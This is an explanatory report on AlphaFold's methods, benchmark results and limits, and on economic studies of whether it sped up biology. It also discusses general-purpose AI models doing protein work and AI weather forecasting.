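# Scientific and economic gains from AlphaFold-style AI, and whether restricting such tools would cost military and diplomatic strength

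## What does AlphaFold do, and what kind of tool is it?

AlphaFold is an AI system, built by the London laboratory Google DeepMind, that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Because it is the standard example of what AI can do for science, people also cite it to argue that a country gives up scientific and economic gains, and with them military and diplomatic strength, if it slows or restricts AI. Whether that argument holds depends on how large the gains are, whether they turn into national strength, and whether the proposed restrictions would apply to a tool like AlphaFold at all.

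### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Almost all organisms build their proteins from the same 20 amino acids, and DNA encodes their order, using three letters for each one. The amino acids attract and repel one another, so the chain folds into a particular shape. This shape, called the protein's structure, largely determines what the protein does, because it controls which other molecules can fit against the protein. Faulty folding plays a part in Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis.

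Most drugs work by fitting against a protein too. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, give the example of HIV. The virus needs an enzyme, HIV-1 protease, in order to replicate, and researchers found early in the AIDS epidemic that particles with a disabled protease were not infectious. Structural biologists published the enzyme's structure in 1989. It had a well-defined pocket, chemists designed molecules to sit snugly in the pocket and block it, and the US regulator approved the first such drug, saquinavir, in 1995. (Six years is unusually quick. Regulators had opened a fast track for AIDS drugs, and 10 to 15 years is more typical.)

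Until recently the only dependable way to determine a protein's structure was by experiment, mostly X-ray crystallography or, later, cryo-electron microscopy. Hill and Stein estimate that a single protein took months to years and cost on the order of $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s researchers have deposited about 130,000 unique protein structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the field's public archive. Protein sequences are much easier to obtain because they can be inferred from DNA, and public databases now hold hundreds of millions of them. Fewer than 0.1% of those have an experimental structure. Coverage is much better for human proteins, but Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, 2021) found that decades of experiments had determined the structure of only 17% of their residues (the individual amino acids in a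 chain).

For half a century, people tried to compute a protein's structure from its sequence. Testing every possible shape is infeasible. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, and that trying 10^13 of them a second would take longer than the age of the universe. Simulating the physics in detail proved very hard even for moderate-sized proteins. The approach that eventually worked draws on evolution.

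### How AlphaFold 2 works

The breakthrough came with the second version of the system, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in detail in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Given a sequence, AlphaFold first uses standard programs to search large databases for related proteins in other organisms and line up the results in a table, with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. If the PDB already holds the structure of a close relative, AlphaFold can use it as a template, though it does nearly as well without one.

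The table contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 20 and 85 lie far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. A mutation at position 20 may spoil the fit unless position 85 changes to compensate, so in the related proteins that survive, the two positions tend to change together. Positions that vary together are therefore probably neighbours, and enough pairs of neighbours determine a fold. In the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral regards the ability to extract this information from evolutionary history as the fundamental breakthrough in AlphaFold 2.

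The main part of the network, which Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer, extracts those pairs. It works on both the table of relatives and a second table, which has an entry for every pair of residues in the protein describing how the two relate. Forty-eight blocks in a row update both tables. The network uses correlations among the relatives to update the pair table, and the pair table influences how the network weighs the relatives. For any three residues A, B and C, the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so a table that breaks this rule cannot describe a real object. The designers therefore had each block revise the entry for a pair using the other two sides of the triangles that contain it. This layout makes the rule easy for the network to learn, although it does not enforce it.

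The structure module places the atoms, treating each residue as a free rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and repeated updates move them into a fold. Neighbouring residues need not stay joined during these updates, so every region can adjust at the same time. A conventional physics program corrects the bonds at the end. The module's output also goes back through the whole network for further refinement. Jumper and colleagues tracked the intermediate structures and found that some proteins reach their final shape within the first few blocks of the network. For ORF8, a very hard protein from the Covid-19 virus, the network kept rearranging pieces through nearly all of its blocks.

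Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold gives every residue a confidence score called the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how closely the distances around that residue would match an experimental structure. Users commonly trust the path of the chain where the score is above 70, treat the prediction with suspicion below 70, and mostly disregard it below 50. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the score rose almost one for one with true accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76. That makes it useful across large numbers of proteins, but a prediction for a particular protein can still score high and be wrong.

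Training was cheap by the standards of modern AI. The network trained for about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, using PDB structures released up to April 2018 and about 356,000 predictions by an earlier copy of itself. couteiral estimates the cost at roughly $80,000 in 2026 cloud prices. The data cost far more to produce, but public science had already paid for it. Hill and Stein's figures for experimental work imply, very crudely, that the 130,000 structures now in the archive cost about $13 billion.

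### The blind test

Researchers had claimed to solve protein folding before, so the field tests predictions in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years since 1994, its organisers have released the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or soon will, but have not made public. Competitors predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. A common measure, the Global Distance Test, gives roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to the correct position. Assessors had long regarded a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. According to Hill and Stein, winning teams rarely averaged above 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in the fourteenth round (CASP14) in 2020.

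AlphaFold's median error along the backbone of the protein chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Both error figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of residues and apply to domains, the compact sections of a protein, which are easier to predict than whole chains. On 3,144 whole chains with no close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, still about the width of a carbon atom. John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said the problem was in some sense solved.

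AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, and about two hours for one of 2,500. That speed let DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) build a free public database, which opened in July 2021 with 365,000 predictions and expanded a year later to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein then known. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predictions for academic and commercial use, and in September 2026 it added thousands of paired structures from viruses that matter to human health. It is no longer the largest such collection. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes a far larger open atlas made with a tool named ESMFold2. Because so few known proteins have an experimental structure, the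 confidence score is the only evidence of quality for nearly all of these entries.

### What AlphaFold 3 added

Proteins work by interacting with other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 handled only protein chains. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the method to DNA, RNA, ions, small molecules such as drugs, and proteins with chemical modifications. The user lists the components, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure they form together.

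The design keeps the pair table and cuts the processing of related sequences from 48 blocks to four. The larger change is at the end, where a diffusion module replaces the rigid bodies. AI image generators use the same technique. During training, the developers took known structures, shifted the atoms at random, and had the network predict the true positions. The network has to learn local chemistry, such as bond lengths and angles, to correct small shifts, and the overall layout to correct large ones. To make a prediction, the program starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise step by step, guided by the pair table. Nothing in the procedure is specific to amino acids, so the same network can handle a drug or a strand of DNA.

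Diffusion models produce sharply defined structures even where the network is uncertain, and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 tended to draw these stretches as long, loose ribbons that were easy to recognize as unstructured, but a diffusion model may give them a compact, plausible shape. Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data so that the new model would imitate the ribbons, which greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

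On a test set of 428 proteins with a small molecule attached, AlphaFold 3 put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position far more often than standard docking programs did, even though those programs started from the solved protein structure and AlphaFold 3 had only the sequence and the chemical formula. In 4.4% of cases, however, AlphaFold 3 made a basic error in a molecule's handedness, so that part of the structure was a mirror image of the real one. A chemist could not use such a prediction without correcting it.

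### What remains unsolved

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold mostly predicts a single static structure. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs target, is open when alone and closes when a drug binds. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form with or without a drug, and running it repeatedly from different random starts did not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. This is largely because AlphaFold was trained on the PDB, which contains static structures.

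The other large gap is in predicting binding, which matters a great deal for medicine. For antibodies, AlphaFold 3's best prediction was still improving after 1,000 separate runs on the same target, which suggests that much of its success comes from generating many predictions and choosing well among them. CASP (2026), in the plan for its seventeenth round, lists complexes of antibodies and other immune proteins as a major failure area for current methods. Predictions for drug-like molecules often fall short of experimental accuracy, especially when few similar structures are known. Assemblies of more than 1,000 amino acids with complicated arrangements of parts remain difficult. For RNA, deep learning was usually no better than older approaches in 2024, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

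Progress has also slowed. Predictions at CASP improved sharply for single proteins in 2020 and for protein complexes in 2022, then showed signs of a plateau in 2024. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports that the large majority of methods in the 2024 round incorporated some version of AlphaFold. When CASP asked laboratories for new test proteins, it assumed as a rule of thumb that any protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy.

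couteiral blames the slowdown on the reliance on co-varying positions. Abramson and colleagues are more optimistic, and take their gains on antibodies as a sign that AlphaFold-type models can learn the chemistry of binding without evolutionary clues. The list of failures fits couteiral's diagnosis fairly well. Viral proteins often have few known relatives, and an antibody has no long shared history with the thing it binds. It fits the shape-changing proteins less well, where the lack of suitable data seems explanation enough. Results from the 2026 round came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describe first places in several categories, immune complexes among them, for a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin. Its system runs several prediction engines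 side by side and picks the best candidate. A ranking shows who came first but not how close they came to the experiments, so it does not settle whether the plateau is over.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

By the summer of 2026, DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, says that most of the original authors had moved to other work at DeepMind, including projects built on Google's Gemini language model, or to its sister company for drug discovery, Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter had left DeepMind altogether. John Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, for AlphaFold 2, was leaving for Anthropic.

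Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* quotes outside scientists who did not see the team's breakup as a sign that the science had stalled or that a public good was about to disappear. Moult said DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group pioneered approaches that AlphaFold built on, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" The database and the prediction server are still running, and other groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. In 2020 Moult said AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, but Scientific American points out that this holds for a specific benchmark and not for structural biology as a whole. Moult agrees that many related problems are not yet fully solved.

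According to The Decoder, DeepMind used to organise its science around single grand problems. It is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists across fields and eventually automate parts of research. These systems are a different kind of AI from AlphaFold, but people who make the security argument often conflate the two.

### AlphaFold-style tools and general-purpose models

In the rest of this report, "AlphaFold-style tool" means an AI model trained on scientific data to make one kind of prediction, with no general ability to reason, plan or act. AlphaFold 2 is a clear example. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns predicted atomic coordinates with confidence scores, but it cannot suggest which protein to study, explain a result or write the program that runs it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of intellectual work, including research.

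Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose model that has been used as a software engineer to improve specialised ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source models for predicting and designing biological molecules in just under four weeks, and made them about four times faster on average.

General-purpose models have recently begun to do some of AlphaFold's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and reports laboratory evidence that the designs bind to five targets. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, had twelve coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic predict structures from the 2024 CASP round without any specialised neural network. The best, Claude Fable 5.2,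 averaged 56.9 on the Global Distance Test with access to sequence and structure databases, and 24.1 without it. The higher figure is close to what the first AlphaFold scored in 2018, though on different proteins. Agents came near AlphaFold 3 when the databases held a close template, but scored less than half as well when they held none.

Researchers disagree about how the general-purpose models do this. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, attributes the results to memory. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested whether models could continue the sequences of little-studied proteins. Only the latest Claude models could, even for 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training had ended. Memory of individual sequences cannot explain that result. More likely, these models learned the statistics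 of protein families from their training data, much as specialised protein models do. But Tu tested sequences, and predicting a fold is harder. For now, AlphaFold 3 keeps a wide lead on unfamiliar proteins.

Tetra-1, which the Chinese start-up SimpleX released in preview on 10 November 2026, is a borderline case because it predicts protein structures, as AlphaFold does, but works like the models that reason in words. It is a language model for biology that alternates between writing text and generating protein structures within a single chain of reasoning, and users can steer it in ordinary language towards the shape a protein takes under particular conditions. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, relays the company's claim that Tetra-1 beats both AlphaFold 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 on proteins unlike any known one. It should probably be classified by how broad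 its abilities are. If it can plan a research project or write software about as well as it folds proteins, it is a general-purpose model with an unusual extra skill. If its reasoning is of little use outside biology, it is closer to AlphaFold with a conversational interface.

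## Has AlphaFold sped up biology?

AlphaFold is one of the easier places to look for the scientific gains a country might lose by restricting AI. AlphaFold 2 does one well-defined job, and its accuracy surprised the field. Researchers got the code and the first predictions in the same month, July 2021, so economists can compare biology before and after that date. So far they have found much better evidence that AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study than that it increased how much biologists produce.

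### Laboratories kept doing experiments

Laboratories kept determining protein structures through slow, expensive experiments after AlphaFold's release, which suggests that its predictions can't fully replace them. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the PDB between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, and found no slowdown after the release in July 2021. The laboratories weren't just clearing a backlog, since more than 60% of new deposits by the end of the period used data collected after the release. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

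One reason is that predictions are not accurate enough for every purpose. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experimental structures. Hill and Stein report that the team estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. According to Berkeley Lab, whose scientists took part, the team concluded that biologists should treat predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and confirm the details by experiment. Experiments can also answer narrower questions, such as what shape a protein takes when a particular drug is attached.

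A less flattering explanation is that structural biologists are highly trained in this work, many have tenure, and they may continue past the point where it is useful. Hill and Stein raise this possibility but lean against it, because good journals keep accepting the results. (The referees are presumably structural biologists too, so this is weaker reassurance than it looks.)

Laboratories have also begun using predictions in the experiments themselves. About three quarters of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample came from X-ray crystallography, in which a team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and records the pattern of scattered waves. The pattern shows how strong the waves are but not their phases (where each wave is in its cycle), and the team needs both to work out the structure. The usual solution is molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar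 protein as a provisional model to interpret the pattern. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence, so before 2021 the method was least useful for poorly understood proteins.

A predicted structure can serve as the provisional model instead. Before AlphaFold, laboratories used molecular replacement for just under half of the proteins that resembled nothing in the PDB, and afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. The share for proteins without a close enough relative had been about 40 points lower than for the others, but by early 2024 the gap was below ten. Teams can also record in the PDB which starting model they used. By the end of the period, more than half of those working on proteins without a close relative named an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of other teams. This is unusually direct evidence that AlphaFold caused the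 change, since the researchers reported what they had used. It measures how often they use predictions, but not how many weeks they save.

Any saving of this kind comes late in the process. A team first has to clone the gene, get cells to produce the protein, purify enough of it and, for crystallography, get it to crystallise (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*). Most attempts fail along the way. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, produced PDB structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose. A prediction may help a team design a better experiment, but the team still has to purify the protein. That probably explains a good part of why total output has hardly changed.

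### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists never determine protein structures but use those that others have worked out, and AlphaFold may matter more to them than to those who do. Hill and Stein describe the work of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential for fertilization, but did not know how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold supplied a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. Pauli's team then hypothesized that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer, tested this in the laboratory, and published the result in 2024.

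Hill and Stein tested whether such cases reflect a broader effect. They used SwissProt, a catalogue in which trained biologists link proteins to the important papers about them, to follow 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% were "solved", meaning they already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out, so a prediction added little. For the other 92%, the "unsolved" proteins, it added a lot of information. If AlphaFold matters to other biologists, research on unsolved proteins should have grown relative to research on solved ones.

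Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. Some invented numbers show how it works:

| Invented example | Papers a year before AlphaFold | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved proteins | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Unsolved proteins | 200 | 216 | +8% |

AlphaFold increased the number of papers on unsolved proteins by an estimated 20%. Those papers rose only 8%, from 200 a year to 216, but papers on solved proteins fell 10% over the same years for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold. If the same reasons affected both groups, papers on unsolved proteins would have fallen to 180 a year without AlphaFold, and 216 is 20% more than that.

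The method assumes that without AlphaFold the two groups would have changed by the same percentage. Nobody can check this directly, but Hill and Stein found that the groups moved more or less together from 2017 to 2020, which makes the assumption believable. They used percentages because the solved proteins started with roughly 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so there was no reason to expect both groups to gain the same number of papers.

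With the real data, Hill and Stein estimate that papers on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on solved ones, depending on how they count papers about several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40%. When they also counted a protein as solved if a fairly similar protein had a solved structure, the overall estimate fell to between 7 and 17%.

The rise is only relative. The regression results imply that recorded papers fell in both groups after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 23 to 29% for unsolved ones. Much of this fall is probably an artefact, since SwissProt's curators take time to add new papers. If they added papers on unfamiliar proteins sooner than the rest, part of the estimated effect would be an artefact too. Even with perfect records, a relative rise would not show whether AlphaFold created additional research or only redirected it. Based on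 the group averages, moving about one paper in twenty from solved to unsolved proteins would produce a 22% relative rise without any extra papers. The finding is therefore good evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research, but much weaker evidence that it changed the amount.

The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with how rarely papers cite AlphaFold. Taken at face value, a 35% rise means that roughly a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not have been about those proteins without AlphaFold. Yet only about 2% of protein papers that year cited any of the three papers that AlphaFold's users are asked to cite. The rate was about 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins, which is consistent with AlphaFold causing the shift, but it was still very low. Hill and Stein suggest that many people use the database without citing it, which is plausible, though a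 great many people would have to be doing so.

Hill and Stein's other test also supports a positive effect, but it doesn't estimate the size precisely. The AlphaFold Database left out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so they compared very short proteins on either side of this cutoff. Research on those with predictions grew much faster, but the plausible range for the increase in 2024 is twofold to two-hundredfold.

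Drug research has not shown the same shift. Early in the search for a drug, researchers test whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no detectable move towards unsolved proteins in published tests of this kind. Their estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the one in basic research. Companies also keep many of their tests private.

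If drug research really has not followed, Hill and Stein think a lack of knowledge about the proteins is a more likely reason than a lack of useful targets left to solve. Researchers need to know what a protein does and how it contributes to a disease before its structure can help them start a drug project. Papers linking unsolved proteins to disease did increase, but mostly from 2023, so drug developers may not have caught up yet. Structural biologists are unlikely to have already solved all the useful targets. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

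### Are biologists exploring or staying close to home?

Structural biologists also seem to have changed what they work on. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 PDB entries to see how often laboratories chose a new kind of protein. They grouped proteins into families whose sequences are at least 70% identical, and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same family more than a year earlier. The one-year gap allows for projects already under way. Before AlphaFold 2, the novel share of the average project was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued.

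Novelty did not rise, so the 4.4 points depend on the assumption that the decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line, though it might have levelled off anyway. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at the time and that other AI models for proteins were appearing. But the change was concentrated where AlphaFold should matter most, among proteins it predicts with confidence and in papers that cite it. Papers that cited AlphaFold studied 38.3% more novel proteins than other papers from the same years.

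That last comparison proves little on its own, because researchers who already planned to study unusual proteins have more need of AlphaFold. But if this fully explained the difference, the novelty of papers that did not cite AlphaFold should have fallen faster than before, as the more adventurous projects left that group. Sun and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Their evidence for a causal effect is therefore stronger than a correlation alone, but not conclusive.

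The result is a little surprising, because AI models learn from existing data and usually work best where data are plentiful, so they might be expected to keep scientists on familiar ground. Sun and colleagues argue that the effect depends on where a tool improves a researcher's chances the most. Imagine a laboratory that has time for only one project, with a 60% chance of solving a familiar protein and a 10% chance of solving a strange one. A tool that raises the first chance to 80% and leaves the second at 10% makes the strange protein a less attractive choice than before, even though it is no harder to solve. Sun and colleagues call such tools data-reinforcing. If a tool instead raises the chances to 66% and 20%, the strange protein is still the riskier choice, but the chance of solving it has doubled while the chance for the familiar one has barely changed. Laboratories that had been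 put off by the risk may now try. Sun and colleagues call these tools frontier-expanding, and they think AlphaFold is one.

Their example of a data-reinforcing tool is molecular replacement, which traditionally required the known structure of a closely related protein. AlphaFold has partly removed that requirement by supplying provisional models for proteins that have no such structure to draw on.

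Sun and colleagues found a similar shift outside structural biology. They used a language model to identify 248,191 papers that used structural information, then looked at which genes those papers discussed. By 2025, the share dealing with genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. The rise was 5.2 points when compared with papers that didn't use structures. This agrees with Hill and Stein's main result, but comes from different data and a different comparison group.

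Mohnen and Gans, however, find nearly the opposite about exploration. They followed 530,495 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly. For proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently along their full length, they estimate that deposits of experimental structures rose by 41%, and that deposits for proteins already in the PDB rose by 64%. Deposits for proteins with no earlier structure did not increase. The newly solved proteins tended to be closer than before to proteins with known structures, and entirely new folds became less common.

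Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of novelty. Sun and colleagues treat a protein as novel if it is less than 70% identical to anything deposited earlier. Mohnen and Gans point out that two proteins sharing more than 30% of their sequence almost always have the same fold. A protein whose closest solved match is 50% identical therefore counts as novel under Sun and colleagues' definition, even though its fold is probably already known. The two teams also use different baselines, as one compares against an earlier trend and the other against proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

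This does not fully resolve the conflict. Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) adds to it, finding that structural biologists are moving away from proteins AlphaFold predicts well, especially those that few other researchers need. According to Hill and Stein's summary, Qian finds a meaningful shift within narrow classes of protein, away from those with average confidence scores above 90. Hill and Stein find almost no shift across the PDB as a whole. The average score of the proteins that laboratories solved fell by about one point, which is small compared with the usual spread of more than ten. If well-predicted proteins were attracting 41% more deposits, that average should, if anything, have risen. Mohnen and Gans call the studies complementary, but the findings seem harder to reconcile than that suggests.

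Biologists outside structural biology seem to be paying more attention to proteins that lacked a structure. Two teams found this independently. It is still unclear whether structural biologists are exploring more unfamiliar shapes.

Future AI models will train on the structures that laboratories deposit now. Mohnen and Gans find that structures showing a protein in a new shape, or bound to another molecule, have become more common. AlphaFold is weak on both, so these data should be valuable. But if laboratories deposit fewer structures of proteins from new families, later models will have less data on the proteins for which predictions are poorest. Laboratories have little reason to consider this when choosing their next project.

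### Why adopters gain more than the field does

The most impressive figures come from comparing scientists who use AlphaFold with those who do not. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed about five million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures for the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. They found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than others in structural biology, but publish only 2.5% more papers.

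Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* says the group was commissioned to do the study, with support from Google DeepMind, but kept control of the methods and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) later described the result as an increase of over 40% in *novel* structures, which conflates two findings. The 45 to 49% figure covers all experimental structures, and the tendency towards novel ones is a separate result.

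The PDB is growing at much the same rate as before despite an increase of almost half among AlphaFold users, partly because those users account for a small share of deposits. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold. If the tool raised those teams' output by 45%, then without it they would have deposited about 14 structures for every 20 they did deposit, and the whole field would have deposited 94 instead of 100. A gain of about 7% for the field, spread over three years, is easy to miss. Hill and Stein do say that deposits since 2021 may be slightly higher than before.

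Selection could explain some of the rest. In a hypothetical field, 100 laboratories each deposit ten structures a year. Twenty of them win large grants, hire more people and adopt the latest tools, including AlphaFold. The extra money and staff alone raise their output to 14.5 structures each. The other 80 lose staff and funding to them and fall to just under nine each. Comparing AlphaFold users with their own past output would show a 45% increase, even though AlphaFold caused none of it and the field's total is still 1,000.

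Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to guard against this by matching researchers with similar earlier careers. But matching can account only for recorded differences, and the data may not include a new grant or a change of strategy. They say they cannot tell for certain whether AlphaFold makes researchers more productive or productive researchers adopt AlphaFold, so their figures are best read as associations. They also use past citations to identify who builds on AlphaFold, which probably overstates how much people use it.

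The number of structures could rise so much faster than the number of papers for simpler reasons. A laboratory may solve one protein ten times with ten different molecules attached, deposit ten structures, and write one paper. This fits well with Mohnen and Gans's finding that most of the growth is in follow-up structures. A paper also needs biological experiments, analysis and writing, which a faster route to the structure does little to speed up.

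Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found increases similar to AlphaFold's 2.5% for most of the other recent advances in structural biology that they examined. Their results for medicine are mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited by clinical articles, but the researchers and laboratories that built on it saw no significant increase in such citations.

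*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) avoids the selection problem by comparing all structural biologists, whether or not they used AlphaFold 2, with life scientists in other fields, before and after its release. Structural biologists did not publish more papers, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%, their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4%, and they moved away from their earlier lines of research. This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of adopters with non-adopters, but the estimates could also reflect anything else that affected structural biology in particular around 2021. The pandemic may have done so, since it created a sudden demand for the structures of viral proteins.

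### Who benefits

The gains seem unevenly spread. Yu finds that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to successfully incorporate AlphaFold 2 into their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened. Lead authors on protein structure papers also became more experienced on average. AlphaFold 2 is free, but it may still favour people who already have good research questions and the laboratory to pursue them.

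*AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found a levelling effect among universities. Divakaruni and colleagues ranked 500 universities and tracked their shares of the protein research published in 17 top journals. In structural biology, the 364 lowest-ranked universities together published about 24% of these papers before the first AlphaFold and 30% by 2023. In other protein research, their share rose from 26% to 30% in the two years after AlphaFold 2. The paper found no similar change in less prestigious protein journals, or in top-journal papers on other subjects.

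Both results could be true, since a highly cited scientist may work at a lower-ranked university. But most of the rise in structural biology came in the two years after December 2018, when the first AlphaFold won at CASP. That version was much less accurate than AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind published no database of its predictions, so it is hard to see how it could have changed who gets into *Nature* so quickly. The rise in other protein research came after AlphaFold 2 and is easier to credit to it. Even there, Divakaruni and colleagues measure shares, so one group of universities can gain only if another loses, and a gain doesn't show that the field as a whole moved faster.

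## Has AI brought similar gains to other sciences?

Protein structure suited AI unusually well, for three reasons. Public science had spent decades collecting clean data in the PDB. The goal was precise, since a network can learn to reduce the measured distance between an atom's predicted and true positions. CASP tested every method blind, so outsiders could quickly tell whether a new one worked. Few other sciences have all these advantages, and it has been much harder to show what AI has achieved in those that lack them.

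### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting meets all three conditions. Forecast errors are easy to measure, each day's weather is a new blind test, and the field has decades of records. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trains its AI models on data from 1979 onward in ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather. ERA5's successor, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

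A conventional weather forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, made by combining satellite, aircraft and weather station readings with a recent forecast. A supercomputer then solves physical equations to calculate how that state will change. Most AI models start from the same estimate but replace the equations with a neural network. ECMWF's main AI model predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, reaching 15 days after 60 steps.

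The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing official AI forecasts in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI forecasts' errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics model for most variables. For rain, this gives up to an extra day's notice. ECMWF also runs 51 slightly different AI forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. The AI system produces these more than ten times faster than the physics system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

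The US weather agency, NOAA, followed with its own AI weather models in December 2025. *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, a CBS News report, cites agency figures that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the physics model needs, not counting training. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News that much of the AI models' skill comes from their training data, which the older physics models largely produced.

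Forecasters still need those older models for other reasons. ECMWF's AI model uses a coarser grid than its physics model, 31 kilometres compared with 9. It also tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, although it predicts their tracks better than the physics model does.

Researchers disagree about how well AI forecasts record-breaking weather, which matters most for public warnings. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, a natural worry with any system that learns from the past. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that such comparisons are unfair because most of the AI models were trained to keep their average squared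 error low.

Suppose the temperature in three days is equally likely to be 34°C or a record 42°C. A model trained in this way will predict about 38°C, so it will never forecast the record. A single run of a physics model will give something close to 34°C or 42°C, and will sometimes get the record right. This doesn't make the physics model better, since a single run simulates one possible outcome, while the trained model predicts the average outcome.

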